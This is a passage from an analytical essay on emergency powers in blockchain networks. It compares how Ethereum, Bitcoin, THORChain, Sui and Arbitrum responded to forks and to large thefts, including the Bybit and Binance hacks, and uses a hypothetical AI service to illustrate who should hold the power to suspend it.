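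A small group can also take charge in an emergency. In March 2013, a software bug split Bitcoin in two. A few developers and mining pool operators agreed in an online chat to return to the older version, and one operator said he could restore its majority of mining power single-handedly. *Analyzing the 2013 Bitcoin fork* (Narayanan, 2015) attributes the quick resolution and limited damage to the developers' competence. But nobody had an interest in keeping that split going. In 2017, people disagreed about the goal, and neither the developers nor the miners could settle the matter alone.

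Exchanges and wallet companies also had more influence than ordinary users. Many people rely on a full node chosen by their wallet company instead of running their own, so the companies behind SegWit2x could have moved customers to the new rules by default. Exchanges also decide which network's coin to sell under the name "bitcoin". These companies retreated anyway, which suggests that they expected too many customers to object. But nobody counted the objectors, and counting nodes would not have worked, since one person can run many. The evidence for the power of ordinary users is therefore indirect, because it comes from the decision of six executives to call off a fork they expected to go badly.

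Ethereum's split in 2016 may have made people involved in Bitcoin more cautious. The Bitcoin developer Peter Todd had argued that a similar split would be worse for Bitcoin, because more people used it in commerce. Shops and customers who did not follow the news could send or receive coins on the wrong network.

### Speed, vetoes and leaving

| Change | Time taken | Who could block it | What the losing side kept |
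|---|---|---|---|
| The DAO refund | 33 days from theft to fork | Most miners, or users and exchanges that stayed with the old software | The old network and an equal balance of ETC |
| SegWit | 20 months from proposal to activation | Miners with just over 5% of the power, until most miners rejected their blocks | An equal balance on Bitcoin Cash |
| 2-megabyte blocks | Cancelled after five and a half months | Users and exchanges that stayed with the old software | Their bitcoin, and the choice of using Bitcoin Cash |

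Ethereum acted faster because its developers largely agreed and the waiting period before the thief could withdraw the funds gave them a deadline. Bitcoin's slowness protected it from a rushed change, but it also delayed SegWit, which its developers considered an improvement and which eventually won broad support. As with Compound's timelock, a delay that protects against a bad new rule also slows the response to a harm that the existing rules allow, such as the theft from The DAO.

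Both networks made it easy for dissenters to leave, and neither side excluded its opponents' balances, which Hive later did. But dissenters couldn't take the name, most of the developers or the other users with them, and a copied ledger, unlike a copied AI model, is of little use to someone who is alone with it. Ethereum Classic and Bitcoin Cash both survived, but most people who held equal balances after the splits would have done far better to keep the majority's coin. In April 2026 a Bitcoin Cash coin traded at about $443 and a bitcoin at about $66,800.

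### Why Ethereum did not repeat the rescue

Ethereum has not reversed a theft this way since, although some later thefts were much larger. In August 2021 a thief took more than $610 million from Poly Network, a service for moving assets between blockchains, and returned it within about two weeks. The 2025 theft from the exchange Bybit was even larger.

The main difference is how much time developers have to respond. The DAO's rules kept the stolen ether in a known place for weeks, and even so, Wilcke warned that a change would soon become impractical. Most thieves can move or sell what they take within minutes. Once the coins are sold, developers would have to choose between cancelling coins held by buyers who might have done nothing wrong and letting the thief keep the proceeds. Assets can also leave Ethereum. The Poly Network theft involved three blockchains, and a fork of Ethereum could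 have changed balances on only one of them.

The threat to the network was also smaller. The DAO's attacker had about 5% of all ether, and attackers could have taken another 10%. By 2025 Ethereum had grown so much that even the Bybit theft involved well under 1%. Holders who had lost nothing had much less reason to accept the risk of another split.

A contested fork would also do more damage now, because Ethereum carries many assets besides ether. If the network split, every dollar-pegged token would exist twice, but its issuer would still hold only one dollar for each pair. The issuer would have to choose which network's tokens to honour, and lending applications that depended on those tokens would probably have to follow. Fracassi and colleagues identify such issuers as a possible source of central control over Ethereum, along with the services that supply outside prices to smart contracts.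 In 2016 the developers mainly needed the cooperation of miners and exchanges. A similar rescue today would also need the consent of a few token issuers.

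## THORChain and Sui: two decisions about stolen money

Thieves took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit on 21 February 2025 and could start selling it immediately. Most of it passed through THORChain, a network whose validators could have closed that route but chose to keep it open. Three months later, validators on another network, Sui, froze most of the money stolen from one of its exchanges and then voted to recover it. The two groups had similar technical powers but stood to gain and lose very different amounts by using them.

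### Where the Bybit money went

Bybit kept its ether in a multisig. According to *RiskTagger* (2025), the attackers tampered with the website of Safe Wallet, the software that Bybit's signers used. The signers thought they were approving a normal transaction, but they were authorizing the replacement of the program that guarded the funds. Requiring several signatures gave little protection, because the signers relied on the same falsified website. The attackers took 401,000 ether and 113,000 tokens whose value is tied to ether.

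Five days later, the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). It listed dozens of the thieves' addresses and encouraged exchanges and other cryptocurrency services to block transactions from them.

THORChain lets people exchange coins that exist on different blockchains. To exchange ether for bitcoin, a customer sends the ether to a vault on Ethereum. THORChain's validators, who have deposited its token, RUNE, as security, jointly control that vault and a similar one on Bitcoin. Once they see the ether arrive, a group of them signs a payment of bitcoin to the customer. The customer doesn't need an account or identification.

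The Defiant's *Should THORChain Have Processed Bybit Hack Funds?* puts THORChain's volume at $5.9 billion and its fees at $5.5 million for the ten days from 22 February. By the end of those ten days, the thieves had turned nearly 500,000 ether into bitcoin. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that 72% of the stolen funds had gone through THORChain. That is about $1 billion, so the thieves' own trades made up only part of the volume. Some of the rest probably came from traders profiting from the price gaps that such large orders create.

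The price of RUNE rose by about a third in the six days after the theft, from $1.21 to $1.63, and was back at $1.21 in early March. For a short time, validators therefore gained from both the fees and the higher value of their deposits.

### Three votes to halt, four to resume

Three of THORChain's validators voted to halt trading in ether, and other validators reversed the decision almost immediately. Oleg Petrovsky, a developer at THORSwap, a service that uses the network, explained that three votes can halt a chain but four can undo the halt. One of the three validators, known as TCB, then spoke publicly about the vote. The Defiant's *Bybit Hackers Launder Funds Through THORChain Shattering Daily Volume Record* reports that the network's lead developer, known as Pluto, resigned hours later, on 27 February.

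The same rule still applied in 2026. According to announcements by THORChain's developers that year, three votes are enough to change an "operational" setting, such as whether trading is open. Expelling a validator took the votes of 63 of the 93 then active. Chad Barraford, one of the developers, said that if five validators enable something harmful, six can vote against it. So three validators can stop trading, four can restart it, five can stop it again, and so on until one side runs out of supporters. If all 93 voted, a halt would last only if at least 47 of them supported it.

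This rule works well for a technical fault, because nearly everyone wants a halt once they hear about the problem. When people disagree about whether to halt at all, a minority can stop the network only until its opponents find one more vote.

The fees were large for the network but modest for each validator. If 93 validators had split all $5.5 million equally, each would have earned about $59,000 in ten days. The real figure was probably lower, because THORChain also pays the people who supply the coins in its vaults. Bybit bore the direct loss, and the wider harm fell on whoever the North Korean government might use the money against, but neither had a vote.

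THORChain's validators had used their power to stop withdrawals only a month earlier. In January 2025, when the network owed about $200 million it could not pay, its founder, JP Thorbjornsen, and the validators froze its savings and lending programs, which locked up almost $100 million of savers' money. Taylor Monahan, a cryptocurrency investigator, complained that the only funds THORChain had ever frozen belonged to legitimate users.

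The technology did not require validators to serve the thieves either. Chainflip, a rival with a similar service, changed its software several times to keep them out, and so gave up the fees that THORChain earned.

### Sui froze first and voted later

On 22 May 2025 an attacker took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange made of smart contracts on Sui, according to The Defiant's *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users*. Sui's validators added the attacker's two addresses to a list and refused to process transactions from them. This froze $162 million, but the attacker had already moved the rest.

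Validators can freeze funds because a transaction on Sui needs signatures from validators with about two thirds of the stake, so those with just over a third can block it by refusing to sign. The validators acted without first holding a vote of stakers, which would have come too late. The freeze gave Sui's community time to decide what to do, much as the waiting period in The DAO's rules had done for Ethereum in 2016.

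Cetus then asked for a vote on returning the money to its users. Sui Foundation's *Cetus Incident Response Onchain Community Vote* explains the rules. The foundation, which supports the network's development, organized the vote but excluded its own stake. Validators could vote yes, no or abstain, and their votes were weighted by the tokens staked with them. Unlike on Solana, stakers could not override their validator's vote, but they could move their tokens to another validator. The proposal would pass if validators with more than half of the stake voted yes or no and the yes votes outweighed the no votes. Validators with just over a quarter of the stake could therefore have approved taking money from an account without its owner's signature, although validators would still have had to install the necessary software.

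The actual result was much clearer, with 90.9% of the stake in favour and less than 1% against. About 8% abstained or did not vote. Voting opened on 27 May and closed two days later, the earliest the rules allowed. This gave stakers little time to move their tokens, but a longer vote would hardly have changed the outcome with a margin this wide.

The developers made the upgrade as narrow as they could. It let one specified address act in place of the attacker's two addresses, for two transactions whose exact contents were fixed in advance. Those transactions sent the money to a multisig wallet with six keys, any four of which could release it. Cetus, the foundation and the security firm OtterSec each held two keys. OtterSec was supposed to check every payment against the published repayment plan, and the foundation would sign only if another signer could not. But the wallet did not enforce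 these roles, so Cetus and the foundation could have released the money without OtterSec.

The foundation also lent Cetus money to add to its own reserves, so that users could recover everything they had lost. The foundation stayed out of the vote but had a stake in the outcome, because the vote would help a company that owed it money. It had also designed the procedure and held two keys.

| | THORChain, February 2025 | Sui, May 2025 |
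|---|---|---|
| Who could stop the thieves | Validators, by closing trade in ether | Validators, by refusing transactions from two addresses |
| How many had to agree | Three, unless more voted to resume | Validators with just over a third of the stake |
| What they earned if it continued | A share of $5.5 million in ten days | Ordinary fees on a few transactions |
| Who bore the harm | Bybit and other outsiders | Users of an exchange on Sui |

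Sui's validators had almost nothing to gain by letting the thief continue. If users had lost $162 million more, many might have left Sui, and the tokens that validators and their customers had staked would probably have fallen in value. The validators' decision protected the victims but also served their own interest, so it doesn't show how they would act if the victims were strangers and the fees were large.

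### What THORChain's validators did next

In another theft, in April 2026, an attacker took $292 million from Kelp DAO's bridge, a service for moving assets between blockchains. LayerZero, the company whose technology the bridge used, said that North Korean hackers were probably responsible. After an emergency council on another network, Arbitrum, froze part of the money, the attacker began to exchange the rest, mostly through THORChain. In 24 hours THORChain handled $394 million and earned about $456,000, according to The Block's *Kelp DAO exploiter launders $80 million worth of ETH, mostly through THORChain* (2026). Its usual volume was between $10 million and $35 million a day. The network kept trading, and its official account stated that it had no administrator's key and was "neutral because the code is neutral".

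On 15 May a validator that had joined two days earlier stole about $10.7 million from THORChain itself, exploiting a flaw in outdated signing software to reconstruct the key to one vault. Rekt's *THORChain* (2026), an anonymous and hostile account, reports that the network's software detected the shortfall and halted automatically. Developers then asked validators for further halts, noting that each needed only three votes. Trading stayed closed until some time in June, while the validators installed fixes and moved funds to new vaults. Rekt asks why THORChain's emergency powers have only ever protected its own assets.

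One answer is that software can check whether a vault holds what it should, but a person has to judge whether a customer's ether is stolen. This explains the automatic halt in May but not the freeze of January 2025, when people decided which of the network's creditors would have to wait.

The written guidance for validators follows the same pattern. *SOP for disabling a chain* (olegpetroveth, 2026) advises them to "halt often, halt early" if they suspect an attack, a software fault or missing funds. It does not list money stolen elsewhere as a reason to halt. The guide also tells validators to keep their identities secret, even during a halt, so that nobody can put pressure on them. This secrecy makes the network harder to capture, but a victim or a court would struggle to find the people who voted to resume.

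Basis Desk's *THORChain Resumes Swaps Amid North Korea Scrutiny* (2026) reports that a software fault stopped trading on 31 October 2026 and interrupted the laundering of money stolen from an exchange. On 3 November validators voted to reopen trade in bitcoin, ether and other coins, despite warnings from the FBI and analysts that the laundering would resume. Basis Desk uses AI to write its articles, so the details may be unreliable. If the account is right, nobody had to persuade the validators to halt trading this time, because the fault had already stopped it, but they chose to restart it rather than wait.

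### The neutrality argument

THORChain's supporters defend this record on principle. They argue that a network that can block thieves can also block dissidents, because the software can't distinguish between them and whoever controls the blocking decides who counts as a criminal.

Steem's history supports this. Its original witnesses froze a company's tokens in February 2020 for what they considered good reasons, and within three months their successors had frozen and then seized the accounts of political opponents. Governments can use the same power. *Blockchain Transaction Censorship*, by Wang, Xiong and Knottenbelt, reports that some validators and applications began to reject transactions connected with Tornado Cash after the United States sanctioned it. This affected people who wanted privacy as well as criminals.

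Having the power to block transactions may also lead to court orders to use it. On the Bitcoin Development Mailing List, a developer recalled that Craig Wright, who falsely claimed to have invented Bitcoin, had sued him and others to recover coins that Wright said were stolen. The developer warned that if developers show they are willing to stop undesirable transactions, judges may order them to freeze addresses, so on this view it is safest never to start blocking them.

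THORChain's developers also made practical arguments in a public discussion after the Kelp DAO theft, which Raynalytics (2026) summarizes. They said that thieves can defeat address filters by passing money through three wallets, and that one of the best filters had missed the largest suspicious exchange. They argued that a pause would have to be permanent, because the stolen coins would still exist whenever trading resumed. They also said that Ethereum and Bitcoin process stolen money, yet few people demand that those networks stop. One participant compared THORChain to a highway, which society needs even though criminals drive on it.

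The practical arguments are weaker than the principled one. A complete halt in ether trading needs no filter. It would have inconvenienced honest customers, but on an ordinary day in 2026 they exchanged at most about $35 million, and they could have used other services. THORChain resumed trading after the theft of May 2026, although the thief still had the money. Even a temporary halt is useful, because each day of delay gives exchanges and token issuers more time to identify and freeze what they can of the stolen money.

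The comparison with Ethereum and Bitcoin is also imperfect. On THORChain, three people can change a setting to stop a kind of trade. Its validators also pay customers from a common fund each time they sign a payment from a vault, so their role is closer to handling trades than to building the infrastructure for them. Ethereum and Bitcoin have no such setting, and their validators and miners make no such payments.

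The worry about dissidents is harder to answer, but it is mainly an argument against validators having the power to impose a halt, and THORChain's validators already have it. A government that wanted to stop a dissident's payment could demand a halt even if the validators had never used one against thieves. Refusing every request may make such demands less likely to succeed, but it also gives anyone who steals enough ether a reliable way to sell it.

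Sui's approach carries the opposite risk. The upgrade covered only two transactions, but the earlier freeze required no vote, and validators could use the same kind of list against anyone. Few people doubted that the attacker had stolen the money, but in a disputed case the same procedure would let holders of a majority of the stake confiscate a minority's property without a court hearing from the owner.

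*Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) cites a Bybit survey of 166 blockchains, which found that 16 could already freeze funds and another 19 could do so after small changes. VeChain, one of those named, objected that its validators had gained this power through a community vote in 2019 and that no administrator could use it alone.

Networks can limit the danger. In November 2025, after a theft from the exchange Balancer, a group of seven key holders at the staking service StakeWise recovered $20.7 million. The StakeWise team then started a vote to give up the power used in the recovery. Elem and Talmon recommend that emergency bodies lose their authority unless members regularly renew it. Such limits would protect dissidents better than a promise of neutrality that validators drop when their own money is at risk.

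### Whose losses count

Elem and Talmon collected 705 incidents and examined 52 interventions in detail. Small groups of key holders typically stopped an attack in about 30 minutes and appointed councils in 60 to 90 minutes, while votes took days or weeks. The five cases they classify as decisions by vote have the highest average success rate, 88%, but this is weak evidence of how well votes stop an attack, because in two of them, the Sui vote and Ethereum's fork after the theft from The DAO, the thief was already unable to move the money. Votes are useful for deciding what to do with funds that somebody else has already frozen.

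They also propose a formula for choosing between emergency arrangements. The expected cost of an arrangement is

*C* + Σ *p* × (*T* × *D* + *B*).

*C* measures the drawbacks of having the power at all, including lost trust. For each type of incident in the sum, *p* is its probability, *T* the time needed to stop it, *D* the damage it does per hour and *B* the disruption that stopping it causes.

Suppose one type of incident has a 10% chance of happening and does $2 million of damage an hour, and stopping it causes $5 million of disruption. A council that takes one hour to act has an expected cost of 0.1 × (2 + 5), or $0.7 million, plus *C*. A vote that takes 72 hours has an expected cost of 0.1 × (144 + 5), or $14.9 million, plus its own *C*. The council is the better choice unless people's distrust of it costs at least $14.2 million more than their distrust of the vote.

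The answer changes if all the damage falls on outsiders and the members count only their own losses. *D* is then zero, and both arrangements cost $0.5 million plus *C*. Having no way to stop the incident costs the members nothing, so they should choose that. If they also earn fees while the incident continues, stopping it faster leaves them worse off. THORChain's validators were in roughly this position in February 2025, except that they also risked prosecution and damage to their reputation. Sui's validators were closer to the first case, because the damage was to their own network.

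THORChain thus passes a purely technical test of the power to stop, since three people could halt the trade within minutes. It fails in practice because the people with that power had reasons not to use it. Dispersing control did not help, because a halt could last only if the validators willing to give up the income outnumbered those determined to keep it.

A community that runs a profitable AI service would face the same choice. Suppose Alder's operators earn $500,000 a day from their model, and the police report that fraudsters are using it to steal from people who have never heard of Alder. Under THORChain's rule, three operators could suspend the service and four could resume it minutes later. The operators would probably act quickly if a fault exposed their own customers' data, for the same reason that Sui's validators did. Chainflip's example shows that a network can turn away profitable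 customers to protect strangers, but the fraud victims could not safely count on Alder's operators to do the same.

Alder could require more votes to resume the service than to suspend it, and hold the income from any disputed period in reserve for victims. Better still, it could give the decision to people who receive none of the income. Each change would have drawbacks. The May 2026 attacker became a THORChain validator by depositing about 635,000 RUNE. A competitor who bought three such positions at Alder could suspend a harmless service until a large majority voted to resume it.

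## Arbitrum in 2026: an emergency council, a slow vote and a court

At THORChain, three validators could halt trading and four could restart it minutes later. On Arbitrum, a network that runs on top of Ethereum, any nine members of the twelve-person security council can freeze stolen money immediately, but only a vote of token holders, which takes about seven weeks, can release it. The council froze money this way twice in 2026, and both times a court became involved before the vote had finished.

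Arbitrum processes transactions itself, which keeps fees low, and relies on Ethereum for security. Holders of its token, ARB, can vote on the network's software and on who sits on the council.

### The KelpDAO freeze

The first case was the $292 million theft from Kelp DAO's bridge. The bridge relied on a single verifier to confirm that messages from other blockchains were genuine. On 18 April 2026 an attacker got a false message past it and took 116,500 rsETH, Kelp's token for staked ether. LayerZero, the bridge's supplier, criticized Kelp for using only one verifier. Kelp replied that this was LayerZero's default, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026). The attacker used much of the rsETH as collateral to borrow ether from the lending application Aave, leaving Aave with about $190 million in bad debt. About 30,766 ether, worth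 $71 million, ended up in an account on Arbitrum.

In its notice on Arbitrum's forum, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council explains how it moved the ether without the key to that account. People can send instructions to Arbitrum from Ethereum through a contract called the Inbox, which normally identifies the true sender. The council replaced the Inbox's code with a version that could name any account as the sender. It then sent an instruction in the attacker's name to transfer the ether to an address that only a governance decision can unlock, and restored the original code. It did all of this in one Ethereum transaction so that nobody else could use the altered Inbox. The law firm Travers Smith, in *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key*, calls the decision "surprising and perhaps controversial".

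The freeze must have happened at 11:26 pm Eastern time on 20 April, the time that The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* gives. The notice gives the same hour on 21 April, but The Block had already reported the freeze at 12:26 am that day. The notice probably combined the Eastern hour with the date in UTC, the standard time that blockchains use, which was already 21 April.

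The freeze therefore came two days after the theft, although Robby Greenfield wrote in the replies to the notice that it came "within hours". Another member had suggested that if the response took hours, the system worked well, but if it took days, Arbitrum should reconsider its monitoring or the number of signatures it requires. By that standard, the April response was slow. The council had spent some of the time on technical checks and had received information from law enforcement about the attacker's identity. It saved about a quarter of what Kelp had lost, and could do so only because the attacker had left that part on Arbitrum.

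### Seven weeks to release the money

Token holders had to pass a constitutional proposal to release the ether, the kind that Arbitrum requires for changes to its core software. *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒 about a later constitutional proposal, describes the stages such a proposal goes through.

| Stage | Usual time |
|---|---|
| Discussion on the forum | 7 days |
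| Advisory poll on Snapshot | 7 days |
| Wait before on-chain voting | 3 days |
| On-chain vote | 14 days |
| Timelocks and confirmation between Arbitrum and Ethereum | About 18 days |
| Total | About 49 days |

The April proposal would give the ether to DeFi United, a joint effort to cover the losses from the theft. Among the other contributors, the software company Consensys and its founder Joseph Lubin gave 30,000 ether, and LayerZero gave 5,000. By 8 May the proposal had 182.2 million votes in favor, or 90.96% of the total, and nearly all the other voters had abstained, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026).

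Only 18 days had passed since the freeze, too few for a week of discussion, a three-day wait and a 14-day vote. This was therefore almost certainly the advisory poll. The remaining stages would normally take another 35 days, so the ether could not have moved before about 12 June. Hardly anyone voted against the release, so disagreement among voters did not cause the delay. The same stages apply however popular a proposal is, and they exist mainly to give people time to notice a bad one.

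### The creditors of North Korea

The delay also gave other claimants time to appear. Charlie Gerstein, a lawyer, posted a restraining notice to the DAO, dated 30 April, in the proposal's discussion thread. Gerstein, in *[Constitutional] AIP*, wrote on behalf of people who had won three US court judgments against North Korea between 2010 and 2016. The judgments totaled about $877 million before interest, more than twelve times the value of the ether. A federal court in New York had authorized Gerstein to serve the papers on the DAO. The notice identified the address where the council had put the ether, forbade the DAO to transfer any property in which North Korea had an interest, and warned that disobedience was punishable as contempt of court.

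The creditors' claim depended on showing that North Korean hackers had taken the ether and that taking it gave North Korea an interest its creditors could seize. Aave disputed both points in an emergency motion. It argued that North Korea's role was speculation and that a thief does not gain ownership of stolen property by holding it briefly.

Aave's argument about ownership is the stronger of the two, because otherwise the victims of a theft could end up paying the thief's old debts. But the attacker stole rsETH and then obtained ether largely by borrowing it, and courts can treat property obtained by deceit differently from property taken outright. The argument about identity was awkward for Arbitrum because its council had publicly said that it acted with law enforcement's input on the attacker's identity.

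A court order on 1 May restricted the DAO from moving the money. The lawyer Gabriel Shapiro, who had defended the takeover of BonkDAO, read the order as forbidding any transfer until a further hearing. The judge later modified the order.

While the ether was in the attacker's account, the creditors had nobody to serve with a notice. The freeze put the ether under the control of a group that had a forum, a foundation and a published list of council members, and the court order followed within two weeks. This partly supports the Bitcoin developers' fear that a network that shows it can stop transactions will receive orders from judges. But the New York order concerned money the council had already frozen, and did not require the council to freeze anyone else's.

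### When voters can be sued

A court cannot jail a DAO for contempt, so some voters feared they would be personally liable if they approved the transfer, and American courts had already given them reason to worry.

In 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a federal regulator, sued Ooki DAO for running an unregistered trading service. The service's founders had transferred control from their company to the DAO, partly because they believed this would protect it from regulators. A court in California allowed the commission to serve the lawsuit through the DAO's help chat and online forum, and accepted that the DAO was an unincorporated association that could be sued. Nobody answered on the DAO's behalf, and in June 2023 the court ordered it to pay about $644,000 and close its website.

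*Samuels v. Lido DAO* came closer to making individual members liable. An investor who had lost money on Lido's token argued that Lido was a general partnership, in which each partner can be liable for all the debts of the business. In November 2024 a federal judge in California found this plausible enough for the case to continue. The judge kept the investment firms Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly in the case because the plaintiff alleged that they had taken part in running Lido, but dismissed a fourth investor, Robot Ventures, because the complaint contained too little about what it had done.

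That ruling addressed whether the investor could sue and did not establish that the firms were partners. Even so, it suggests that a large holder who votes and speaks on the forum takes a greater legal risk than one who does nothing. That risk helps with accountability, because an injured person may find someone to sue, but it also discourages participation in organizations that already struggle to meet their quorums. A DAO can reduce the risk by registering as a legal entity, as Wyoming allows, but registration gives it an official address where a regulator can easily find it.

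### Who stopped the Binance thieves

An attacker took about $6.36 billion from the exchange Binance on 29 October 2026, across ten blockchains and mostly within 20 minutes. It was the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. The analysis firm TRM Labs attributed it to North Korea in *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* (2026), but North Korea's mission to the United Nations denied involvement.

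Several companies that issue dollar-pegged tokens can block any account from moving them. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) gives the times of the first freezes, based on TRM's count. The theft began at about 20:05 UTC.

| Who acted | What they stopped | Time since the theft began |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 971 million USDT, and about 1.77 billion in all | 56 minutes |
| Circle | 823 million USDC | 59 minutes |
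| Ripple | 40.5 million RLUSD | 1 hour 56 minutes |
| World Liberty Financial | 27.8 million USD1 | 2 hours 5 minutes |
| Arbitrum's security council | 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB, worth about $30 million | 4 hours 3 minutes |

The council acted far faster than in April, perhaps because it could reuse the same method. Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026) adds that the forced transfers used up the account's next transaction numbers, which cancelled any transfers the attacker had already signed with those numbers. But the council's $30 million was about 1% of the $2.7 billion that TRM counted as frozen. Companies acting alone, without a vote, had frozen nearly all the rest.

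These companies decide for themselves when to freeze tokens. *Behind Binance Hack, a Reckoning Over Who Controls Crypto* (Weeks and Kharif, 2026) reports that Binance and the US government both asked for the freezes. Until recently, Circle waited for a court order, which often came too late to help. Critics complained that Tether followed no consistent rule. Circle and Tether together issue 86% of all dollar-pegged tokens in circulation. World Liberty Financial has links to President Trump's family. A customer whose tokens one of these firms froze by mistake could sue the firm but could not vote to replace its managers.

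About 42% of the stolen money was soon beyond the attacker's reach, compared with 3% after the Bybit theft of 2025. Novaknown warns against attributing the difference to a better response. The Bybit thieves took almost entirely ether, which no company can freeze, whereas much of what was stolen in the Binance theft was in tokens with an issuer.

*Binance's $6.4B hack* (crypto research regulation lab, 2026) reports that the attacker exchanged about $325 million in USDT for $285 million in ether in roughly 20 minutes, accepting a 12% loss to get rid of the tokens. Another account deposited 60 million USDT with Aave and borrowed ether against it before Aave froze the affected markets. The attacker ended up with more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin, worth about $2.4 billion, and neither Ethereum nor Bitcoin had a council that could take these back. The attacker also took 970,500 SOL, and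 品傳媒 reported that 80% of it had been moved out and exchanged for bitcoin through THORChain.

In the thefts of 2025 and 2026, a company or small council that could act alone usually recovered some of the money, but the money was lost if nobody could. This is good evidence that central control helps to stop thieves quickly, but not that it prevents thefts, since Binance is itself a company and lost money from its own accounts.

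### The second release vote

On 5 November Binance asked Arbitrum's token holders to return the ether and ARB. It said it had already used its own money and a reserve fund to cover customers' losses, and would put the returned assets towards that cost. As in April, the release would require a temporary change to the Inbox.

This time the legal preparations came first. Three Binance companies offered unlimited compensation to the Arbitrum Foundation, Arbitrum's developer Offchain Labs and the members of the security council if the transfer led to claims against them. The offer did not cover ordinary voters and delegates. Binance also promised to pause the proposal if a court restricted the transfer.

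By 2 December, 160.6 million ARB had voted in favour, just above the quorum of 150 million, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026). That is about 1.6% of the ten billion ARB created at launch. Voting was due to close on 4 December, and the assets could not move for at least 18 days after that. The freeze, which took four hours to impose, would last at least 53 days.

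The 74.6 million frozen ARB were worth about $12 million at early November prices, and they carried enough votes to make up half the quorum for rewriting Arbitrum's core software. A thief who kept them could have used them in later votes, so the freeze also protected the voting system. If Binance gets the tokens back and keeps them, it will have the same voting power.

Meanwhile Binance had gone to court in Abu Dhabi and obtained a worldwide freezing order for $6.5 billion, as DL News' *Binance obtains $6.5 billion freezing order for stolen crypto* reports. Unchained's *Abu Dhabi Ruling Gives Binance a Legal Path to Reclaim Billions Frozen* (2026) says that 18 companies, including Circle and World Liberty Financial, had to keep the stolen tokens locked. Binance notified tens of thousands of accounts by sending them zero-value transactions with a message in English, Korean and Chinese.

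On 1 December the judge approved a six-week deadline for 11 defendants to hand over the assets they held. With three days left in the vote, Binance's lawyer told the court that the exchange also had an agreement in principle with the Arbitrum Foundation, according to Basis Desk's *ADGM Sets 6-Week Asset Handover in $6.3B Binance Hack* (2026).

In May a court restricted a transfer that token holders supported. In December a foundation was settling with a claimant over assets that only token holders could release. A judge can order a foundation to cooperate, but its officers do not have enough votes to carry out the order themselves. If token holders had refused, the court would have had to decide whether to pursue those who voted no. Neither court faced that decision, because there was almost no opposition in either case.

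### How narrow the emergency power is

Defenders of the April freeze point out that the money was headed to a sanctioned state, that the council touched no ordinary user's account, and that it could not redirect the ether without a vote. Opponents reply that a council that can freeze North Korean hackers' funds can later be compelled to freeze anyone's. The Defiant's *Arbitrum Froze $70M of Stolen Funds. Was it Wrong?* summarizes both positions and argues for "rules, not rulers".

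Speed is the best argument for the council. Greenfield compared it with Aave, where token holders could not change the risk settings quickly enough after the Kelp theft, while about $8 billion of deposits was exposed to possible forced sales. The council is also useful when nothing has been stolen. In May 2026 it repaired a flaw in the timelock that governs Arbitrum's votes. The flaw concerned the permission that lets approved proposals enter the timelock. *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the notice about the repair, says that no funds were ever at risk, but losing that permission could presumably have left token holders unable to carry out their decisions. The repair took just under three days from the first warning, whereas an ordinary proposal would have taken seven weeks and relied on the faulty timelock.

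The case against the council begins with the extent of its power. The council chose to act within the narrow scope that one supporter on the forum praised, and the software did not limit it. Nine people who can rewrite the Inbox can send a transfer in the name of any account on Arbitrum. Several members who approved of the freeze, one of whom wrote that "governance shouldn't rely on luck," still asked the council to publish the conditions for using this power, who may request it, and what the council must report afterwards.

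Published conditions would help voters judge the council, but they would not restrain nine members who ignored them. Limits written into the code could do more. For example, Arbitrum could let nine members freeze one account's funds for 60 days, or longer if token holders voted to extend the freeze. This power would have been enough for both thefts, and nobody could use it to impersonate anyone. But it could not have repaired the timelock, and the next emergency may also be one that nobody planned for. Arbitrum could keep the broader power for software faults and require more signatures to use it on somebody's account, although it would be hard to write code that distinguishes the two uses.

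The council is more accountable than the companies that froze most of the Binance money. Its members are publicly listed, token holders can vote them out, and it published an explanation of what it had done. The account holder had no hearing before the freeze, but the later vote gave anyone with a claim several weeks to object, and the creditors of North Korea did so. On Sui, by contrast, the vote on the frozen money ended within a week of the theft.

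Arbitrum's combination of a fast freeze and a slow release works well for stolen money, because the victims have already lost the use of it and a few more weeks add little harm. It would work less well for a running service. Suppose a council could suspend the model that Alder's operators run, and only a 49-day vote could restore it. At $500,000 a day, a false alarm would cost the operators $24.5 million, and honest users would lose the service for seven weeks. Council members who knew this might wait too long for proof of danger. They would be less reluctant to act if a suspension expired after a few days unless they renewed it, but people who profit from the model would then have an early chance to press for its return.

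### Small groups as targets

A council that can act quickly is also worth attacking. In April 2026, the same month as the Kelp theft, thieves stole from Drift, a trading platform on Solana, after gaining administrative privileges over it. Someone with those privileges doesn't need to buy tokens, borrow votes or wait for a timelock that administrators can bypass.

Kelp's bridge had depended on a single verifier, and Binance's loss began in a similar way. Binance said its first investigations pointed to one software engineer's laptop, according to *World’s biggest crypto exchange hit by record $6.3 billion hack* (Matthews, 2026). The attackers used the laptop to reach the systems that approve withdrawals. The blockchains then processed the transfers normally because the signatures were valid.

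Arbitrum's requirement of nine signatures is much safer than any of these, as long as the signers check independently. Bybit's signers did not, because they all relied on the same falsified website. In April, Arbitrum contributors prepared the transaction and the council verified it before signing. If the members had all used the same tools and trusted the same explanation, an attacker who corrupted both could have obtained nine valid signatures without stealing any keys.

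Users would have little chance to escape such an attack. Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026) cites the monitoring site L2BEAT, which found that 79 of 83 networks built on top of other blockchains give users no time to withdraw before an upgrade takes effect. A waiting period would let users withdraw before a malicious upgrade, but it would also have given both thieves time to move the money off Arbitrum.

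## Optimism and other attempts to repair token voting

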